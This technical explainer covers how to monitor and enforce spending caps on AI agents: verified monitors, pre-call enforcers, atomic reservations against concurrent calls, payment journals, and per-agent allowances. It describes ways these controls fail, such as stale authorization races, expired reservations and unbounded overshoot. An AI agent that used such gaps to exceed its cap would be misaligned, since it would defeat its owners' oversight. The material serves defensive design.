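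STREAM was faster than MonPoly on every query it could complete, so checking a fixed cap quickly doesn't require a temporal logic. But STREAM couldn't compute maxima, and it ran out of memory on the limits set by users, where its query had to treat time as ordinary data. The on-off switch doubled STREAM's running time but barely changed MonPoly's.

These results are weak evidence of how quickly a monitor can check a single payment. The table sizes in the article imply that the logs had one time point per day, so MonPoly calculated about 2,000 sets of totals rather than five million. An agent's log would normally have a separate time point for each payment, so the monitor would have to update the total every time.

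### A monitor with a proof

This kind of code is easy to get wrong, especially the part that handles events leaving a window. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes VeriMon+, a monitor that Basin, Dardinier and colleagues built and proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle then generated the monitor's code from the verified definitions. The proof is about 15,000 lines long, and 750 of those lines concern aggregations and arithmetic.

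VeriMon+ uses its own sliding-window algorithm, which stores the latest timestamp of each tuple in the window and deletes the tuple when that timestamp becomes too old. This handles repeated copies of a payment without keeping a count of them. Unlike MonPoly's block method, it also works for `SINCE`.

The proof shows that every answer the monitor gives satisfies the formula on the trace, and that the monitor eventually gives every answer that no later event could change. For a spending cap, this means the monitor doesn't drop a payment that is still in the window or count one that has left it. The proof doesn't cover the programs taken from MonPoly to read the log and the formula, or the roughly 170 lines of code that connect the parts.

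Basin, Dardinier and colleagues also compared the outputs of VeriMon+ and MonPoly on random formulas and logs. They found that MonPoly calculated maxima and minima incorrectly for windows that exclude the present, such as `ONCE[1d,7d)`, because it mishandled events leaving the window. It also accepted empty intervals such as `[0,0)` and gave wrong answers for them. The developers have since added fixes to MonPoly's development version.

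VeriMon+ was sometimes much slower than MonPoly. In one of the performance tests that Basin, Dardinier and colleagues ran in 2020, the monitors had to find the most frequent value in a random log with 60 timestamps. With 100 events per timestamp, MonPoly took 0.3 seconds and VeriMon+ took 29.9 seconds. With 200, VeriMon+ exceeded the 60-second limit, while MonPoly processed 4,000 events per timestamp in 51 seconds.

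The likely reason is that VeriMon+ recomputes each aggregation in full at every time point and, according to the published definition, searches the whole table once for each group. In this test, almost every event had its own group. A log with a few agents would have only a few groups, so checking a spending cap should be much faster. A formally verified monitor also isn't necessarily slow. On a query that combined three kinds of event, with 1,000 events per timestamp, VeriMon+ took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38.

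Even the verified part has contained a mistake, in how it calculated medians. Dardinier and colleagues corrected it in October 2021, 18 months after publishing the proof. The proof probably couldn't have revealed the error, because the definition of a correct answer and the monitor's calculation use the same median function, so their results match even if that function is wrong.

VeriMon+ can still get an agent's spending wrong if the rule or the log is wrong. Given the version of the spending cap that keeps only amounts, it would evaluate the formula correctly, get $150 for `buyer`, and report no violation. If the program that writes the log omits c5, even the right formula gives $240.

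## Checking the total before a call runs

By the time a monitor reports c5, Acme already has the $90. An enforcer is a program that decides, before a call runs, whether to let it run. Just before c5, the committed total for `buyer`, which includes pending payments that may still complete, is $240. That is within the $250 cap, so checking only the existing total would let c5 through. The enforcer has to add the proposed $90 first, which gives $330, and then refuse the call.

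The formulas from the earlier sections need no changes to check the total before a call runs. The enforcer adds the proposed payment to the trace as a new time point, evaluates the rule, and removes the payment if it violates the rule. The window `ONCE[0,24h)` includes the present, so the sum contains the new amount. Because the refused payment is no longer in the trace, the total stays at $240, and the agent could still make a $10 payment straight afterwards.

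### What an enforcer can block

MonPoly and VeriMon+ only monitor. Two earlier tools, EnfPoly and WhyEnf, enforce rules in MFOTL, but neither supports aggregation, so they can't enforce a cap on a total. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), describe EnfGuard, which can. It divides events into those it can block, those it can trigger and those it can only observe. For a spending cap, the division might look like this:

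| Event | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| the agent's request to pay | block it |
| an alert to the owner, a freeze on the card | trigger it |
| the result of a payment, a refund, a tip added later, a new limit set by the owner | only observe it |

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is enforceable only if the enforcer can block A or trigger B. In a spending cap, A is a new payment and B is the condition that the total is at most $250. No program can undo past payments to make B true, so the enforcer has to block A. Blocking works for the version of the cap that names the current payment, but the version that applies at every time point can be violated without any payment. If the owner lowers the cap to $150 after `buyer` has spent $180, the total is already too high, and blocking calls won't bring it down.

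EnfGuard checks a formula's form before it starts and accepts only formulas it can enforce. Hublet and colleagues prove that the resulting trace always satisfies an accepted formula. They also note that an enforcer generally can't bring about aggregations. For example, EnfGuard couldn't enforce a rule that an agent must donate at least $100 a month by making the missing donations itself.

They measured EnfGuard's speed by replaying artificial logs against the six test policies of Basin and colleagues. With the shortest formula, EnfGuard kept up with 640 events a second and took at most 9.4 milliseconds to respond. With the slowest policy, it kept up with only 20 events a second, with delays of up to 392 milliseconds. MonPoly, which only had to monitor, handled 5,120 events a second on all six policies, the fastest rate tested. Even 20 events a second is more than enough for an agent that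 makes a few payments an hour. The tests involved many triggered events, so the results may apply more to raising alerts than to blocking withdrawals.

Each call should have its own time point. If two calls share one and together exceed the cap, the published algorithm seems to block both, even if either would have fit alone.

### Two calls that read the same total

An enforcer that adds correctly can still let an agent overspend if two calls arrive together. Suppose `buyer` has spent $180 after c1 and c2, and then starts two $60 payments at once. This can happen even when nothing is faulty, because many language models can issue several tool calls in one turn.

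| Step | First call | Second call | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $180 | | $180 |
| 2 | | reads $180 | $180 |
| 3 | $180 + $60 = $240, allowed | $180 + $60 = $240, allowed | $180 |
| 4 | pays $60 | | $240 |
| 5 | | pays $60 | $300 |

Both checks are correct for the total they read, but the second is out of date by the time its payment goes through. Ten simultaneous calls would bring the total to $780.

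Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this "stale authorization". In the paper's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two transfers of one credit start, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. Both go through, and the team's spending reaches 11 credits. Locking the two accounts doesn't prevent this, because the transfers change different accounts and conflict only through the team's budget.

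To prevent the race, the program has to check the total and set aside the money in one atomic step, meaning one that no other call can interrupt. For a simple running total, a single database statement is enough:

`UPDATE budget SET committed = committed + 60 WHERE agent = 'buyer' AND committed + 60 <= 250`

The program sends the payment if the statement changes a row and rejects it otherwise. The database locks the row during the update, so the second call waits and then reads a total of $240. Adding $60 would make $300, so the condition fails and only one payment goes out.

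The $60 set aside is a reservation. A sliding window needs slightly more work, because old payments have to drop out of the total. The program can store each reservation with its time, lock the agent's record, add up the reservations from the last 24 hours, and insert the new one before unlocking the record.

The lock lasts only as long as the check, while the payment may take seconds or days. Two $30 payments could be in progress at the same time, since $180 + $30 + $30 is only $240. The idea goes back to Patrick O'Neil's 1986 article on the escrow method for databases. As Peng and Wu describe it, transactions reserve portions of a shared quantity so that they can run at the same time without breaking a limit on the total.

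### Releasing a reservation

A reservation should end only when the program knows what happened to the money.

| What the program knows | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| the payment succeeded | it becomes spending and counts until it leaves the window |
| the final amount was lower | the difference becomes available again |
| the payment definitely failed | the full amount becomes available again |
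| the call timed out | it stays |
| the owner stopped the agent | it stays |

Letting reservations expire after a few minutes keeps forgotten ones from using up the cap, but it can also let the agent exceed the cap. Call c3, for example, timed out, but Beta did receive the $60. If the reservation had expired after ten minutes, the agent could have spent the same $60 again.

Writing the reservation to disk before sending the payment helps the program recover from a crash. If the program crashes before writing the reservation, the payment hasn't gone out. If it crashes afterwards, it may find a reservation without a result when it restarts. The program can't tell from the reservation whether the payee received the money, so it has to keep the reservation until the payment provider confirms the outcome. It can also send the payment again with the same idempotency key.

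Sending a payment before recording it could leave it out of every total. Keeping reservations only in memory has the same effect, because a crash erases them all. The check also fails if two copies of the program run at once, each with its own total.

### MasuGate

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protects shared limits in this way. Each rule and each action names the shared data it uses, such as `team-budget:research`. MasuGate runs actions that name the same data one at a time and lets all others run in parallel. It keeps the name locked while it checks the rule and records the effect.

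MasuGate guarantees that the results match those of running the calls one at a time in some order, with each call checked against the totals just before it takes effect. If one call finished before another started, it comes first in that order. Peng and Wu prove this assuming that every action declares all the shared data it uses and that every change to that data goes through MasuGate. The guarantee would no longer hold if a script wrote to the database directly.

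In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50.

| Method | Average number of transfers that went through |
|---|---|
| check the total, then pay | 79.4 |
| the same, with the policy language Cedar making the decision | 80.8 |
| one lock for the whole system | 50 |
| MasuGate | 50 |

In the Cedar setup, the application looked up the total and passed it to Cedar with the request, so the total could change before the transfer. The result therefore doesn't show a fault in Cedar itself.

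A single lock also prevents overspending, but it makes unrelated payments wait for each other. In another test, clients made transfers from 16 separate budgets. When each transfer required 10 milliseconds of protected work, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. With no such work, the single lock was slightly faster, because MasuGate's extra steps took more time than they saved.

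Waiting for human approval leaves more time for the race to happen. A manager may approve a purchase when there is room in the budget, and another agent may spend the money before the purchase goes through. The system can check the total again after the approval, or reserve the amount before requesting approval. Peng and Wu tested both with competing transfers and a one-second wait for approval. Checking again prevented overspending, but every transfer waiting for approval lost its room in the budget to a competing transfer, while none did when the system reserved the amount first.

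A reservation ties up part of the cap while the manager decides, so it needs a deadline in case the manager never answers. Letting the reservation expire is safe here because the payment hasn't gone out yet, as long as a late approval can't send it.

Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock, and compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit checks and charges the daily cost in one step, and no user exceeded that limit. But it checked team budgets and stock before the purchase without reserving anything. With the toolkit, an average of 71.6 purchases went through, 12.6 of them invalid. With MasuGate, an average of 70.6 went through, all valid. An atomic check on one cap doesn't protect another, so if a payment counts toward both an agent's cap and a cap shared by several agents, the program has to reserve room in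 both or in neither.

These tests used scripts instead of language models, and all the budgets and purchases were in one PostgreSQL database. A payment to an outside company can't be part of a database transaction, so Peng and Wu suggest reserving the amount, sending the call with an idempotency key, and settling the reservation when the outcome is known. They leave the design and testing of this approach to future work.

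### Payments that outlast the agent

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment through an outside provider and gets no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The pause stops new requests, but the hotel payment may still go through minutes later, or may already have gone through.

The payment service writes every payment to a permanent journal before allowing it to run. To close a trip's accounts, the service stops accepting new entries and waits until each recorded payment has either finished or can no longer happen. A timeout, a paused agent or a request to cancel isn't sufficient evidence of either. The same standard of evidence is a good one for releasing a reservation.

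Nandi and colleagues use the proof checker Lean to prove that no further payment can then occur. If the provider also reports outcomes truthfully, the journal shows exactly which payments happened. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service, and it covers a model of the service, not the program itself.

Nandi and colleagues tested the program with a simulated payment provider. They ran 864 sequences of steps, including lost replies and payments that the service abandoned before sending. Of these, 768 reached a final outcome, and the other 96 correctly stayed open because a payment might still have happened. They also killed the service at 15 points while it was sending a payment.

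Five kinds of scripted client then tried to pay in eight situations each. Some made one request per situation and others made three, but each kind caused eight attempts to collect money and four completed payments.

The service marks a payment as claimed before sending it and never retries a claimed payment, which prevents double payments after a crash. But if the service crashes after claiming a payment and before sending it, the payment isn't sent and stays open until somebody resolves it. Retrying with an idempotency key would avoid this delay if the provider handles keys correctly.

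Tests with several workers found an error in the first version. One worker read a payment's status and paused while a second recorded the final outcome. When the first then tried to record its older status, the service treated the two reports as a conflict that it could never resolve. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by locking the journal while a worker fetches and records a status. All 84 cases then passed, but a slow reply from the provider now delays all other writes to the journal.

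The service can also reserve a spending allowance for each task. Suppose a trip has a budget of $500 and one task has claimed $300 of it. If the business ends the task, the $300 stays reserved, because the task may have spent the money or still have payments in progress. An allowance that no task has claimed becomes available again. The service can't automatically recover the unused part of a claimed allowance. The proof doesn't cover rules about amounts.

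### Dividing a cap in advance

Allowances can also replace the shared total. Suppose `buyer` hands work to five sub-agents and gives each $50 of its $250 cap. Each sub-agent's payments then need checking only against its own allowance. The sub-agents can run on separate machines without a common lock, and together they can't spend more than $250. Calls by the same sub-agent can still race each other, so each allowance needs its own atomic check.

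The drawback is that sub-agents can't use each other's unspent money. A sub-agent that needs $60 can't pay, even if the full $250 is still available. If only one of the five has work to do, the effective cap is $50.

When unused allowance moves from one sub-agent to another, the first allowance has to go down before the second goes up, or both sub-agents could spend the same money. If the message raising the second allowance gets lost, some of the cap is unavailable until somebody notices, but the sub-agents can't overspend. Under a sliding cap, recent payments still count, so a sub-agent that spent $40 of its $50 an hour ago can give up only $10.

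The owner could also divide only part of the cap, giving each of the five sub-agents $30 and keeping $100 in a common pool. Small payments then need no coordination, and only larger ones have to reserve money from the pool.

Fireblocks, a company that provides wallets for digital assets, recommends giving each agent its own wallet account. An agent then can't spend more than its balance, and a compromised agent can't access another agent's money. Fireblocks suggests keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. Scheduled top-ups alone don't limit spending in every 24-hour period, because an agent can spend the full balance just before a top-up and again just after. Fireblocks therefore advises combining the balance with an hourly or daily cap.

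### Costs known only after the call

The price of a language model request depends partly on the length of the answer, so nobody knows the exact cost beforehand. A program can reserve the highest possible cost, or accept that spending may go over the cap by a limited amount.

For the first option, the program needs to know the length of the prompt and set a maximum length for the answer. Models measure text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens for the prompt and $25 per million for the answer. A request with 20,000 prompt tokens and at most 8,000 answer tokens can cost up to

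`20,000 * $5 / 1,000,000 + 8,000 * $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.30`

If the answer has only 1,000 tokens, the request costs $0.125, and the other $0.175 becomes available again. This method reduces the number of requests that can run at once. With $3 left under the cap, the program can start ten such requests at once, although 24 would fit at their actual cost.

PayPal uses the second option for requests from its developers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes its gateway, which passes requests to more than 100 language models and is built on Envoy, a program for forwarding network traffic. Before passing on a request, the gateway checks the user's recorded spending and blocks the request if that spending has reached a limit that covers the requested model. It calculates the request's cost and adds it to the total only when the response ends.

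A user at 99% of their budget can therefore start a request of any price. They can also start several at once, because none of them affects the total until it finishes. If a user has at most `k` requests running at once and each costs at most `m`, then spending under a cap of `S` always stays below

`S + k * m`

When the last request starts, the recorded total must be below `S`, and it leaves out the cost of at most `k` requests, including that one. With a $250 cap, 20 simultaneous requests and a maximum of $2 each, spending can't reach $290. To keep spending below $250, the owner could set the cap at $210. The bound holds only if the program enforces both the number of simultaneous requests, `k`, and the maximum cost of each, `m`. Otherwise, the overshoot has no limit.

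Interrupted requests may be another gap. If the client disconnects early, the gateway still writes a log entry, but it updates the spending total from data that arrives at the end of the response. If that data never arrives, the total could be too low.

For a company managing its model bills, a small overshoot is probably acceptable. Sasidharan and colleagues say that warnings typically go out at 90% of an allowance, so users usually hear about a limit before reaching it. PayPal also runs new limits in "shadow mode" first, where the gateway calculates what it would block but lets every request through. An owner could test an agent's new cap this way for a week before enforcing it.

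A payment that can't be reversed needs more caution. With the "upto" option in Amazon's AgentCore, for example, the program can reserve the maximum the agent has accepted. Fireblocks recommends preferring payments with an exact price when the web address or the model's input isn't trustworthy.

### Where the total is kept

In EnfGuard, the sum is part of the rule, and the enforcer calculates it from the trace. Most other systems keep the total in a database or another program, and the rule only reads it. In MasuGate, a daily cap looks like this:

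`deny transfer when budget.spent(principal.team, 24h) + args.amount > budget.limit(principal.team)`

The rule specifies whose payments count and for how long, but the code behind `budget.spent` determines whether it subtracts refunds or includes pending payments.

Keeping the total outside the rule keeps the rule short and lets the database that stores the total also lock it and make reservations. Some changes are still easy. Peng and Wu extended a limit from 24 hours to seven days by changing four lines of policy and none of the trusted code that carries out the transfers. When the same limit was part of that trusted code, extending it required changing the code.

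The stored data also determine which rules are possible. PayPal's gateway keeps a separate total for each user, model and calendar period. An administrator can set a new limit for a group of models, and the limit immediately counts what users have already spent on those models that month. But the gateway can't calculate spending over the last 24 hours from these totals, because a daily total doesn't record when each request ran. With a trace of every payment and its time, it could check both kinds of limit.

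Two recent rule languages for agents focus on the order of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is generating it and has the model try again if the call breaks a rule. Its language includes the predicates `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`, which can require an agent to identify a customer before opening an order, for example, but none of these four adds up amounts.

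Agent-C's rules can also query the tools' data. Kamath and colleagues use this in one rule to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. A spending cap could probably read a total kept by a payment tool the same way. The tool would still have to reserve the money, because the total could change between Agent-C's check and the payment.

Sapien, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe, uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request. The policy is a pattern of allowed tool calls, with operators for sequence, choice, repetition and calls in any order. It has no operator for sums. It can, however, save the details of earlier calls under names and pass them to a check written in Python. A limit on three payments could take the form

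`pay@x . pay@y . pay(amount=PREDICATE(within_cap))`

where `within_cap` adds the proposed amount to the amounts in `x` and `y`. This works for a fixed number of payments. The pattern `pay*` allows any number, and the language has no built-in way to add them all up. The Python check could perhaps read a total from elsewhere. For a daily cap it would have to, because each Sapien policy covers only one task and an agent may carry out many tasks in a day.

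Fireblocks keeps both the total and the rule outside the agent. Its x402 Agent pays for online services through x402, a protocol for payments between programs. According to the documentation, "The agent enforces no spending limit of its own." It can check that the account has enough money, but otherwise it pays whatever the seller asks. Fireblocks' policy rules set the limits and apply when the agent requests a signature for a payment. Because the agent never has the signing keys, the limits still hold if an attacker takes over the machine it runs on. Fireblocks also advises requiring two people to approve any rule change, so that nobody can raise an agent's cap alone.
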